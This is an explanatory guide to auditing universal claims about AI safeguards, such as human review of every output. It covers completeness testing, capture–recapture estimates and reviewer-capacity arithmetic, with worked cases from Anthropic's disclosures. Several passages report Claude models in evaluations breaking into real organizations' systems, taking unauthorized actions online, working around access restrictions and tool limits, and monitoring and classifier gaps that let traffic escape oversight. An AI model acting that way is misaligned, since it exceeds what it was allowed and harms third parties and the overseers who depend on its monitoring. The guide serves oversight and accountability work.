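# Auditing universal claims such as "every output is human-reviewed" in AI deployment

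## What "every output is reviewed" promises, and how to restate it for checking

Companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence often describe their safeguards with universal claims, which state that every member of a group receives a particular treatment. They may say that a person reviews every output, that staff monitor all conversations, or that the company discloses every serious incident. Customers, regulators and journalists rely on such claims because few of them can watch the work being done, and there is usually far too much material for an outsider to inspect item by item. Auditing a universal claim means finding out whether it is true or, more often, how well the available records support it.

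"Every output is reviewed" has the form "for all x in the group, someone reviewed x", and its denial is "there is at least one x in the group that nobody reviewed". A single unreviewed output therefore refutes the claim, no matter how many others were reviewed. Confirming the claim requires a complete list of outputs and evidence that each one was reviewed. A customer who has seen a thousand reviewed outputs still doesn't know whether the rest were reviewed.

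Outsiders may also have an unreviewed output in hand without recognizing it, because review usually leaves no mark. A chatbot's answer that an employee approved looks the same as one that nobody read. The company also controls the wording of the promise. If somebody finds an unreviewed output, the company can reply that it was a test, a draft, or part of a product the promise never covered. Unless both sides agreed on the terms beforehand, nobody can tell whether the company is clarifying its promise or retreating from it. Auditing therefore begins with the wording of the promise, before any data is collected.

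### Population, frame, treatment and exception

Suppose a school tells parents, "We answer every letter." The population is all the items the claim covers, whether or not anyone has listed them. Here, it is every letter that a parent sent. The frame is the list or database from which a checker can draw items, such as the school secretary's register of incoming mail. The treatment is what supposedly happens to each item, in this case an answer. An exception is an item in the population that did not receive the treatment, such as an unanswered letter.

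If one letter slips behind a radiator before the secretary enters it in the register, it belongs to the population but is missing from the frame, and it almost certainly got no answer. The inspector can find a reply for every entry in the register and report a perfect score, even though the claim is false. The register lacks completeness, the property that everything in the population appears in the frame. The missing letters are not a random sample, because the accident that kept this one off the register also kept it from the person who writes the answers. Similarly, if some of an AI product's outputs bypass the logging system, they may well bypass the review queue too.

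People can also disagree about the population, such as whether emails count as letters, or whether a petition with forty signatures is one letter or forty. The principal may sincerely say "every letter" and mean paper letters addressed to the office during term, while a parent who emailed in August feels deceived. People can disagree about the treatment too, since a printed card reading "thank you for writing" is an answer to some and an insult to others. Nobody need be lying, because the claim was never definite enough to be true or false.

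### Restating the claim

Answering seven questions makes a universal claim precise. As an example, an imaginary company sells hospitals a tool for drafting letters to patients and advertises that "every output is human-reviewed".

1. *Which items?* An output could be each draft the tool generates, including those a user throws away, or only the letters that reach patients.
2. *What treatment?* Review could mean opening the draft, reading it through, comparing it with the patient's record, or approving it with power to stop it.
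3. *By whom?* A doctor, a clerk and a contractor paid by the item are all human. If the company drops the word "human", a second AI model could be the reviewer.
4. *Before or after release?* A weekly look at letters already in the mail is a kind of review. It protects nobody from the letters in that week's batch.
5. *Over what period?* The claim might hold since the product's launch, or only since the company hired reviewers.
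6. *With what exclusions?* Appointment reminders, trial accounts and urgent cases are likely candidates.
7. *What finding would show the claim false?*

Once those questions are answered, the advertised claim might read, "Between January 1 and June 30, a doctor employed by the hospital read and approved every AI-drafted letter, except appointment reminders, before it went to a patient." The claim would be refuted by finding any such letter that went out in those months without a doctor's approval or before a doctor approved it.

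The last question needs the most care. A checker should write down the answer before seeing any records, and if possible get the company to agree to it, because afterward it is tempting to exclude each item that doesn't fit the claim. If the company can't name any finding that would count against its claim, it has made no factual claim to audit.

Often the company will leave some of these questions unanswered. The checker should then write out a narrow and a broad version of the claim and test both, rather than silently assuming the kindest or harshest reading. If the claim holds on the narrow version but fails on the broad one, that is a good result, and readers can judge which version they had understood.

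### Small words with large effects

Adding "generally" to "every output is reviewed" turns a universal claim into a claim about an unstated share of outputs, so one unreviewed output no longer disproves it. In ordinary usage, "generally" means more than half, and most listeners would assume much more. "We aim to" and "where we can" instead express an intention or a limit on effort, so disproving them would require evidence that the company did not try.

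In the AI industry, "frontier" models are the most capable models of the day. A developer who promises to test every frontier model before release normally also decides which models count as frontier. The promise may not cover a cheaper variant or an update released under an old name. To check the claim, an auditor needs the developer's rule for classifying models and the list of models it classified as non-frontier.

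Which findings count as being of "similar severity" can depend on who rates them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Claude to search other people's software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, and reports them to the software's maintainers. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's severity ratings with those of expert contractors on 198 reports. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level of each other in 98%. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), human reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, and rated 1,094 (62.4% of the 1,752) high or critical. The two comparisons measure different things, so the lower figure need not mean that the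 model had got worse. But a promise about "every high-severity finding" in the May batch would cover 1,752 items by the model's ratings and 1,094 by the reviewers'.

Verbs need the same attention. On May 22, 2026 Anthropic announced that it had "disclosed" 1,596 vulnerabilities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list that, according to a chart further down the page, this meant Anthropic had reported the flaws to maintainers, not made them public. "Triage" in this trade means reproducing a suspected flaw and judging whether it is real and how bad it is. "We triage every bug that we find," wrote Carlini and colleagues, adding that the most severe ones then go to professional human triagers. At that point they had thousands of findings but human reviews of only 198 reports, so people can hardly have done the first sorting.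 Carlini and colleagues also describe a final step in which they ask another copy of the model whether each bug report is real and interesting. A claim that uses "triage" without naming the reviewer could therefore describe work done by a machine.

### A worked case: Anthropic's vulnerability reports

In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic writes that "every report we send generally reflects" a finding which a human security researcher "has reviewed and confirmed". This is close to a universal claim about human review, but "generally" allows exceptions that "every" would rule out. The next sentence states without a hedge that reports originating with AI "are clearly labeled as such", so one unlabeled AI-originated report would refute it. Elsewhere in the policy, the commitment to review is weaker still, as Anthropic aims to provide human-reviewed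 reports with suggested fixes "where we can".

The seven questions, applied to the sentence on review, get these answers.

| Question | Answer in the policy |
|---|---|
| Which items? | Reports that Anthropic sends about flaws it discovered in open-source software, or in closed-source software that it has authorization to study |
| What treatment? | Review and confirmation of the finding |
| By whom? | A human security researcher, whose employer the policy leaves open |
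| Before or after release? | Before, to judge by the tense of "has reviewed" |
| Over what period? | No dates for this sentence; the policy's effective date of January 1, 2027 concerns its timelines |
| With what exclusions? | None listed for this sentence, though "generally" leaves room for some |
| What would show it false? | On a strict reading, one report that nobody had confirmed; on the hedged reading, too large a share of such reports |

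A checker also has to know whether the sentence was in force when the reports went out. The current text reflects a revision that Anthropic announced on November 16, 2026, which cut the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that nothing else in the policy changed except two related time limits. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* is consistent with that account. It quoted the earlier policy about five months before the revision, and the passages on timing have the same structure as today's, with larger numbers. If Anthropic's account is right, the "generally" was already there in early November, but this doesn't establish how long it had been there.

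As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports across 680 open-source projects, according to a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 1,862 had gone through outside security firms, whose researchers reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real, and write the report. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers and marks them "May contain false positives" on the dashboard.

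The 63% figure does not establish that those reports broke the policy, because the word "generally" permits exceptions. Some maintainers asked for findings that nobody had triaged, and sending them those findings did not mislead them. Anthropic also says on the dashboard that the direct reports went out "without the same independent check", which means that the outside firms did not check them, but an employee may still have done so before they were sent.

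Whether these defenses make the hedged sentence true depends on how many direct reports the recipients had requested and how many an Anthropic employee had confirmed, and the dashboard gives neither number. If no employee looked at any direct report, a person had confirmed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports, or 37%, and "generally" would be wrong in any ordinary sense of the word. For confirmed reports to make up a bare majority, Anthropic's staff must have confirmed at least 682 of the 3,225 direct reports. For nine in ten, they must have confirmed at least 2,717. Requests from maintainers could also raise the share by reducing the number of reports that count. If reports that a maintainer asked to have untriaged are excluded, and staff looked at no direct reports, 1,364 such reports would be enough to put the firm-checked ones in the majority.

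Earlier wordings narrow the uncertainty somewhat. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote, without a hedge, that Anthropic had hired contractors to help by "manually validating every bug report before we send it out". By May 22, Anthropic was reporting that it had sent 1,129 "unvetted" bugs to maintainers, at their request and without further assessment. Read as a standing promise about all reports, the April sentence was false within about six weeks, by the company's own figures. Restricting it to high- and critical-severity flaws, the subject of the paragraph in which it appeared, does not make it true, because the model had rated 175 of the 1,129 bugs as high or critical. An exception for maintainers who ask for unvetted reports would work better, but the April sentence did not contain one.

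Carlini and colleagues foresaw that Anthropic might have to relax its rules on human review. They committed the company to "publicly stating any changes" to its processes before making them. That is also a universal claim, and a single change that took effect before it was announced would refute it. Testing the claim requires the date of the first direct report and the date of the first public notice that such reports existed, but the May post gives a total without dates.

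The wording changed again between May and November. In a saved copy of the dashboard from May 22, Anthropic (2026) labels the direct reports "at their request" and explains that direct disclosure "happens when maintainers specifically request" untriaged findings. By November, the label no longer included "at their request", and the explanation said that direct disclosure "also happens" when maintainers ask. Requests were now one reason among others, and Anthropic did not name the others on the page. A likely one is the shortage of reviewers, which the company calls its bottleneck. Anthropic had also removed the phrase "or we triage them ourselves", which in May described an alternative to the outside firms.

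For the reports in the May count, the request is a good defense, but the claim that an employee checked them is a poor one because Anthropic itself calls them "unvetted." At least 2,096 of the 3,225 direct reports in the November count were not among May's 1,129. The request is a weaker defense for these additional reports because Anthropic no longer attributes every one to a request. The remaining possible defense is that its staff confirmed them, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

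The population of reports became harder to define on October 8, 2026, when the company opened OSS Scanner, which examines the code of open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents it as a response to the limits of manual review. Projects that enroll get reports no person has checked, and enrolling counts as requesting them. The dashboard does not list these reports separately, so some of the 3,225 may be among them. They cannot account for the whole figure, because direct reports were already going out in May. In the November announcement, Anthropic exempts findings without human review, such as the scanner's, from its new deadlines. That exemption concerns timing, and the policy's sentence on review has no matching exclusion.

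The wording most open to refutation is on the service's own page. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company also regularly scans open-source software outside the scanner and sends reports "after they have undergone human review". The sentence includes neither "generally" nor "every", so "reports" could mean all reports or only the typical ones. Many readers will take it as a universal claim. A checker would ask Anthropic what it means before treating it as one, because the answer decides whether a single unreviewed report to a project outside the scanner would refute the claim. The answer might also matter to a regulator who thought the wording deceptive.

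Even the total of 5,087 does not quite match the population that the policy describes. The policy covers reports, including those on closed-source software where Anthropic has permission to look, while the dashboard covers findings in open-source projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including direct reports, were lower in November than in October because the company had stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated its other findings. It also dropped some findings that it had withdrawn. These exclusions are reasonable for counting distinct bugs, but they remove items that belong in a test of "every report we send", since a maintainer who received the same bug twice received two reports.

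A record with one row for each report sent, including duplicates and withdrawn reports, would settle the matter. Each row would need the date of sending, the route (outside firm, direct, or scanner), any request from the maintainer for untriaged findings, with its date, and the name or staff number of any person who confirmed the flaw, with the time and the verdict. The checker would also want dated copies of the policy. Part of this is already public. The ledger of coded entries that accompanies the dashboard includes severity ratings from outside firms. By Anthropic's definition, only findings that a firm has reviewed have such a rating, so outsiders can use it to identify the firm-checked reports. The ledger has no field for a check by an employee.

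Maintainers could supply another part of the evidence without Anthropic's help, because they know what reports they received and whether they had asked for them. If a maintainer received a direct report without having requested untriaged findings, that report would be a possible exception to the strict reading. Only Anthropic's internal records could then show whether someone had confirmed the flaw before the report was sent.

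## Checking whether the company's list is complete

Maintainers are useful to a checker because Anthropic doesn't choose which of its reports they can produce. A sample drawn from a company's own list lacks that advantage. Suppose the hospital-letter company sent 10,000 letters, logged 9,000 of them, and had a doctor approve every letter in the log. The other 1,000 were neither logged nor seen by a doctor. The true exception rate is 10%, but a checker who samples from the log will find no exceptions, even after examining all 9,000 letters, because the unlogged letters can't enter the sample. If the checker instead drew 500 letters at random from those patients received, about 50 would be exceptions.

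Statistical confidence doesn't fix this, because it applies only to the list being sampled. If a checker samples the log and reports "95% confidence", that figure covers the 9,000 logged letters but not the letters missing from the log. Similarly, an inspector who visits only the nuclear sites a government has declared has no basis for confidence about undeclared ones. Checking whether the list is complete requires a separate test that uses evidence from outside the list.

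### Two directions of testing

Financial auditors check sales records in two directions. To find out whether a recorded sale occurred, they start from the ledger entry and look for the shipping note and the customer's payment. To find out whether the ledger omits any sales, they start from the warehouse's shipping notes and look for the matching entries. They need both checks because an invented sale has no shipping note to start from, and an omitted sale has no ledger entry.

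In the International Standards on Auditing, the two properties are "occurrence" and "completeness". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, explains in its audit sampling standard, AS 2315, that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that would include the omissions. For example, to look for debts a company failed to record for its purchases, they can examine the payments it made after the end of the year.

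Auditors choose the direction of a test according to the error they fear. A company that wants to look profitable may invent sales, while one that wants to look solvent may leave out debts. With "every output is reviewed", the damaging items are outputs that nobody reviewed, which would be missing from an incomplete log. It is therefore more important to start from outputs and ask for their review records. Auditors still need to start from the log to catch entries for reviews that never took place.

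Another of the Board's standards, on audit evidence, requires auditors who rely on information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls meant to ensure them. This matters even when the company's log is sound, because a checker rarely receives the log itself. Usually an employee runs a query and sends a spreadsheet, which will be incomplete if the query leaves out a region or stops at the software's row limit for exports. The checker should ask for the text of the query, watch it run if possible, and compare the number of rows before and after the export.

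### Four ways to find omitted items

Tracing is the most direct test. The checker asks patients for letters they received during the period, notes when each one arrived and from which hospital, and asks the company for the matching records. The company must have no say in which patients take part. It also helps to give the company only the date and the patient's reference number. If the company can then produce the exact text and the approving doctor's name, the record probably existed before the request. An employee who has seen the whole letter could more easily create an entry that fits.

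Before counting a letter with no record as an exception, the checker should rule out other explanations. The letter may be an appointment reminder, which the claim excluded, or someone at the hospital may have written it without the tool. If neither explanation holds, the company's list is incomplete. The checker should then look for what the missing letters have in common, such as a hospital, a week or a software version, because a single fault can remove thousands of items.

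Tracing finds only outputs that people outside the company have kept and can recognize. It misses drafts that users discard, because those never leave the system. To cover some of the missed outputs, the checker can use the product through ordinary accounts and privately record every output, as long as the company can't tell those accounts from the rest.

*Gaps in serial numbers* can reveal omissions without outside evidence. If the software numbers each letter when it generates it, and the log skips from 4,811 to 4,813, letter 4,812 needs an explanation. The software has to assign the number before anything can divert the letter. If the logging system assigns it instead, a letter that bypasses the log leaves no gap. Removing the most recent letters also leaves no gap, because the sequence just ends earlier. The check doesn't work with random identifiers, which many systems use. Some databases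 also skip numbers harmlessly when an operation fails, so a gap doesn't prove that someone deleted a letter.

Serial numbers also let outsiders estimate the total number of letters. Suppose patients hand over 19 letters, and the highest number among them is 9,500. If numbering began at 1 and the letters are a random sample, the total should exceed the highest number by roughly the average gap between the numbers, here 500. The usual estimate is 9,500 + 9,500/19 − 1, or 9,999 letters. A company with only 9,000 log entries would need to explain the difference. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after the Allied estimates of German tank production in the Second World War.

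*Reconciliation* compares the log with records that the company keeps for another purpose. Billing records are a good choice because customers complain if the company overcharges them, and the company loses money if it undercharges. Suppose the company billed hospitals for 212,400 letters in June but has only 205,100 in its review log. If appointment reminders account for 6,000 of the 7,300 missing letters, 1,300 remain unexplained. Free trials are never billed, so they would need a separate count. Network logs, which record the traffic between computers, can also cover unbilled use.

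Matching totals don't prove that the log is complete, because the totals will also agree if the log omits 1,300 letters and lists another 1,300 twice. If both systems use the same identifier for each letter, the checker should match the records letter by letter. The checker also needs to know how each system gets its data, because two logs fed by the same software will both omit any letter that software misses.

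*Cut-off tests* check whether items near the start or end of the period are on the right list. For a claim that covers January 1 to June 30, the checker takes letters sent in the last days of June and the first days of July, using the mail provider's timestamps, and sees which period's list contains each one. A letter sent on June 30 but logged on July 2 can be missing from both lists if the company selects June's letters by logging date and July's by sending date. An incident can also happen in one period and be discovered in the next. "All incidents in the first half of the year" might mean those that occurred by June 30 or those that the company knew about by then, and the second reading leaves out any incident discovered after June 30.

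### The evaluation runs that a search missed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs (individual attempts by a model at a test task) "where Claude could have obtained internet access". The review found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Claude's instructions described a hacking exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and Claude broke into a real organization's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April.

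On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To save time, the July review had used an AI agent to search for the relevant material, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The incident was in that set, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization that was going to investigate.

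The fourth incident wasn't in the 141,006 transcripts, so nobody could have found it by rereading them. The mistake was in which transcripts the set included. METR's investigation gave Anthropic a reason to gather its files again for a different purpose, which accidentally tested whether the original set was complete.

The omission made the count wrong, and it also made "The earliest incidents date to April" false, because that is a claim about every incident and the omitted one dated to January. In a letter of September 2, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had relied on the April date to say that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Casar had also asked questions about the frame, including which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could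 affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later.

Anthropic also changed its description of the figure. In September it wrote of transcripts "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". The July wording lacked "we believed", and a reader could easily have taken 141,006 for the number of all such runs. In August the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the AI had had open, unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, but Anthropic had said only that Claude could have obtained access in those runs. But thezvi's larger objection holds regardless of the number. Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so its ordinary monitoring was poor evidence that nothing else had happened.

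Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) concedes much of this. The company had been extending its monitoring of internal AI use, but that work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes as they ran. For the rest, it generally did automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterward.

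Tracing from outside would probably have failed here. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations by July 30, and neither had detected the intrusion, though both held evidence of it. Network logs would have been a better starting point, because any connection from a supposedly sealed test environment to an outside address is an anomaly, whether or not the run is on a list. In July Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular, the partner whose environments were involved, could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

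After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

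The scan found all four incidents again, which is real evidence that it can detect incidents of this kind but weaker evidence that it covered every relevant transcript. By Anthropic's description, the 481 million transcripts included all those from its Frontier Red Team, "many" evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, logs of subagents (helper copies that a model starts), "and more". Even a scan this large may have left out relevant transcripts. A checker would want an inventory of every system that ran a Claude model during the period, with the number of runs each system started and the number of transcripts it contributed to the scan. Computing bills could confirm the number of runs. A random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that never reached the second stage could show how much the first stage had missed.

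One publicly known incident is not among the four. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic disclosed in September that its assessment did not cover this case. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the count of four applies only to the transcripts Anthropic searched. As a count for all testing of Claude, four would be too low if the institute's case was as severe as the others.

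On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies.

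The October cases do not contradict the September statement, which ruled out other cases as severe as the four but made no claim about milder ones. Anthropic considers the October cases "significantly less severe". Some may also have come from outside the 481 million transcripts, because the October report covers the company's internal use of Claude, which Anthropic did not include in its September list of what it had searched.

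Whether the two statements are consistent depends on Anthropic's own severity ratings. If an outsider thinks that wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website is as bad as breaking into a company through a weak password, the September claim is false on that outsider's scale, provided the case was among the transcripts searched. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily ask them how serious the cases were. The September claim would have been much easier to test if Anthropic had published a severity scale before the search, with an example at each level. The October report also covers only the cases Anthropic had "identified to date", so there may be more.

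### Traffic missing from both the safeguard and the log

Anthropic's biological safeguards had a gap that no test of the safeguards' own log could have revealed. Anthropic disclosed it on August 14 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. The safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

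A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The same fault that kept exchanges from the classifier also kept them out of the records that would have shown the classifier had missed them. A checker who sampled the classifier's log during those eleven months could have found that the classifier had screened every exchange in it.

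Because the raw transcripts still existed, a monthly comparison between the number of exchanges on each platform and the number the classifiers screened would have exposed the gap, which averaged about 12 million exchanges a month. Invoices from the firms that employed the contractors could also have revealed it, since they would have shown that thousands of people were being paid to talk to models whose traffic was missing from the log. A checker could also have sent a harmless test message, written to trigger the classifier, through every route people use to reach the models. Any route where the message went through but left no trace in the log was outside the safeguard.

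All three tests work only if someone has thought of the contractor platforms. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the company's list of places where its models could cause harm was missing an entry. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Auditors therefore have to test completeness at two levels, first for the list of systems and then for the list of items within each system. Vendor contracts, access permissions and computing bills are good sources for checking the list of systems, because a platform with 50,000 users shows up in all of them.

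After learning of the gap, Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful answers from a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

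This is a far better basis for a claim about the 133 million exchanges than the classifier's log could have been. Its weak point is the treatment of red-teaming. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have found work with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, staff left 348 unread in the category where misuse would have been easiest to disguise.

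The Next Web also reports a second failure on the same platforms, which Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to the models, and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic wrote that the discovery of the classifier gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many. Under some conditions, a checker can estimate how many items are still missing.

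### Estimating how many incidents no list contains

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish they marked the first time. This method, called capture–recapture, works in principle for any two lists drawn from the same population.

Let N be the unknown number of incidents, n1 the number on the company's list, n2 the number on a list compiled by outsiders, and m the number on both. If the outsiders are no more and no less likely to find an incident because the company listed it, the company's share of the outside list should be about the same as its share of all incidents:

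m / n2 = n1 / N

Solving for N gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the company lists 120 incidents, outsiders list 40, and 10 appear on both. The company has listed a quarter of the outsiders' incidents, so its 120 should be about a quarter of the total, which gives an estimate of 120 × 40 / 10 = 480. The two lists together contain 150 different incidents, which leaves about 330 on neither list.

The estimate depends heavily on m, the number of incidents on both lists. If m were 15, the estimate would be 320, and if it were 5, 960. A common correction for small overlaps, by the statistician Douglas Chapman, adds 1 to each count before the calculation and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 450 here, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 240 to 660. If the company and the outsiders describe the same incident so differently that nobody recognizes it, m is too small and the estimate too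 high. Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.

The harder condition is independence. Write p1 for the chance that an incident is on the company's list, p2 for the chance that it is on the outside list, and p12 for the chance that it is on both. On average n1 is N × p1, n2 is N × p2, and m is N × p12, so the formula gives approximately

N × (p1 × p2) / p12

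The formula returns N when the lists are independent, because p12 then equals p1 × p2. If incidents are twice as likely to be on both lists as independence would predict, it returns half of N.

Conspicuous incidents can easily produce this error. Suppose there are really 480 incidents, 80 conspicuous and 400 obscure. The company lists 60 of each, and outsiders list 30 conspicuous incidents and 10 obscure ones, so the lists still have 120 and 40 entries. Even if the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 22.5 conspicuous incidents (three quarters of 30) and 1.5 obscure ones (15% of 10), for a total of 24. The formula gives 120 × 40 / 24 = 200, less than half the true number. Calculating separately for each group gives the correct totals of 80 and 400, but the checker can do this only by knowing which features make an incident easy to find.

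Copying between lists also lowers the estimate of total incidents. If the outsiders build their list partly from the company's announcements, the overlap grows and the company's list looks more complete than it is. If they instead publish only incidents the company has left out, the overlap shrinks toward zero and the estimate rises sharply, however few incidents there really are.

When no incident is on both lists, the formula requires division by zero and gives no estimate. Chapman's correction gives 4,960 in this example, but that figure comes almost entirely from the 1s it adds to the counts. The data can support a minimum number of incidents but not a maximum. If the two lists are independent and there were fewer than about 1,700 incidents, the chance of no overlap would be less than 5%. Before relying on that minimum, the checker should rule out the possibility that the lists use different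 definitions or that someone failed to match the entries.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture-recapture estimates of nonfatal workplace injuries and illnesses*, applied the method to workplace injuries in six US states. They compared the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, for which employers report injuries from their own records, with the states' workers' compensation systems, which handle claims for medical costs and lost wages. By matching cases between the two sources, they estimated how many injuries appeared in neither. They concluded that both sources were incomplete and that the employers' survey generally missed more.

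The parallel with AI companies is close, since an employer's injury record is also a list of bad events kept by the party they embarrass. A worwho keeps quiet about an injury, perhaps for fear of losing the job, will often be missing from both sources. That makes the lists positively dependent, so an estimate of total injuries that assumes independence will tend to be too low. If the estimate already shows substantial underreporting, the real shortfall is probably larger.

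Applied to Anthropic's searches, the formula gives a misleading answer because the two searches were far from independent. The July review found three incidents and the later scan found four, including the same three, so N = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none were left to find. But Anthropic ran both searches on its own transcripts, so both would have missed an incident whose transcript had been lost. An outside list would be a better second source. The victims were the obvious candidates to compile one, but the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, so their list would have been empty and couldn't have been used for an estimate.

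## Comparing the volume with the reviewers' capacity

Once a checker has a figure for the number of items, even a rough one, simple arithmetic can show whether the reviewers had time for all of them. The calculation needs no access to the company's records. It turns on throughput, the number of items a process can handle in a given time:

daily capacity = reviewers × productive hours × 3,600 / seconds per item

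Productive hours are the hours each person spends reviewing in a day, excluding breaks, training and meetings. The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. If 1,000 reviewers each work six productive hours and take two minutes an item, they can handle 1,000 × 6 × 3,600 / 120 = 180,000 items a day, or 180 each. "Reviewers" means people on duty that day. A product that runs all week needs about 1.4 employees for each reviewer on duty, because most people work five days in seven.

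The same formula gives the staff that a claim requires:

reviewers needed = items per day × seconds per item / (productive hours × 3,600)

It also gives the time per item that a known staff implies:

seconds per item = reviewers × productive hours × 3,600 / items per day

The imaginary hospital-letter company billed for 206,400 letters in June, not counting appointment reminders, or about 9,400 on each of 22 working days. At two minutes a letter, the hospitals would have needed 52 doctors who did nothing else. If they can account for only 20, each letter got 46 seconds on average.

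Whether 46 seconds is enough depends on what the company means by review. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that the average adult silently reads English nonfiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 250-word letter takes 63 seconds. In 46 seconds, a doctor could open and skim the letter, and a fast reader could finish it, but few could also compare it with the patient's record.

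If the company promises review before release, an auditor can also check the claim by timing the responses. When a chatbot gives a 300-word answer five seconds after the question, nobody read it first, however many reviewers the company employs, unless someone wrote or approved the answer in advance.

### The scale of a popular chatbot

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a guide for marketers, reports that this is still the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI doesn't promise that people review ChatGPT's answers, so the number is only a measure of scale here.

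The count is also out of date. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from about 700 million in July 2025. If messages grew in proportion, users now send 4.3 billion a day. Users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Applying that increase to everybody gives 6.4 billion, which is probably too high because many of the 2025 users had signed up long before.

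If each message gets one answer, and a reviewer needs two minutes for it, the results are as follows.

| | Low volume | High volume |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 2.5 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Reviewers on duty to read every answer | 13.9 million | 36 million |
| Share of answers that 1,000 reviewers could read | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| Time per answer if 1,000 reviewers covered everything | 0.009 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

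Both columns lead to the same conclusion. A company with a product of this size and a few thousand reviewers can't have a person read every answer. It could have software screen every answer, so a claim of automated screening easily passes this test. "We monitor all conversations" may therefore be true if it refers to software, but it can't be true if it means that people read every conversation.

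### Estimating an unknown volume

For most products, nobody outside the company has a daily count of outputs. The checker can still find a low and a high value, and should do the calculation with both instead of choosing a number in between.

*Company statements* often give volume in units other than requests. At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) advertised 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. That rate amounts to 8.64 trillion tokens a day. If a typical request uses 1,500 tokens, counting both question and answer, the daily total is 5.8 billion requests. If it uses 50,000, as when an AI agent keeps rereading long files, the total is 173 million. Reviewing even the lower number would occupy 960,000 people at two minutes per request.

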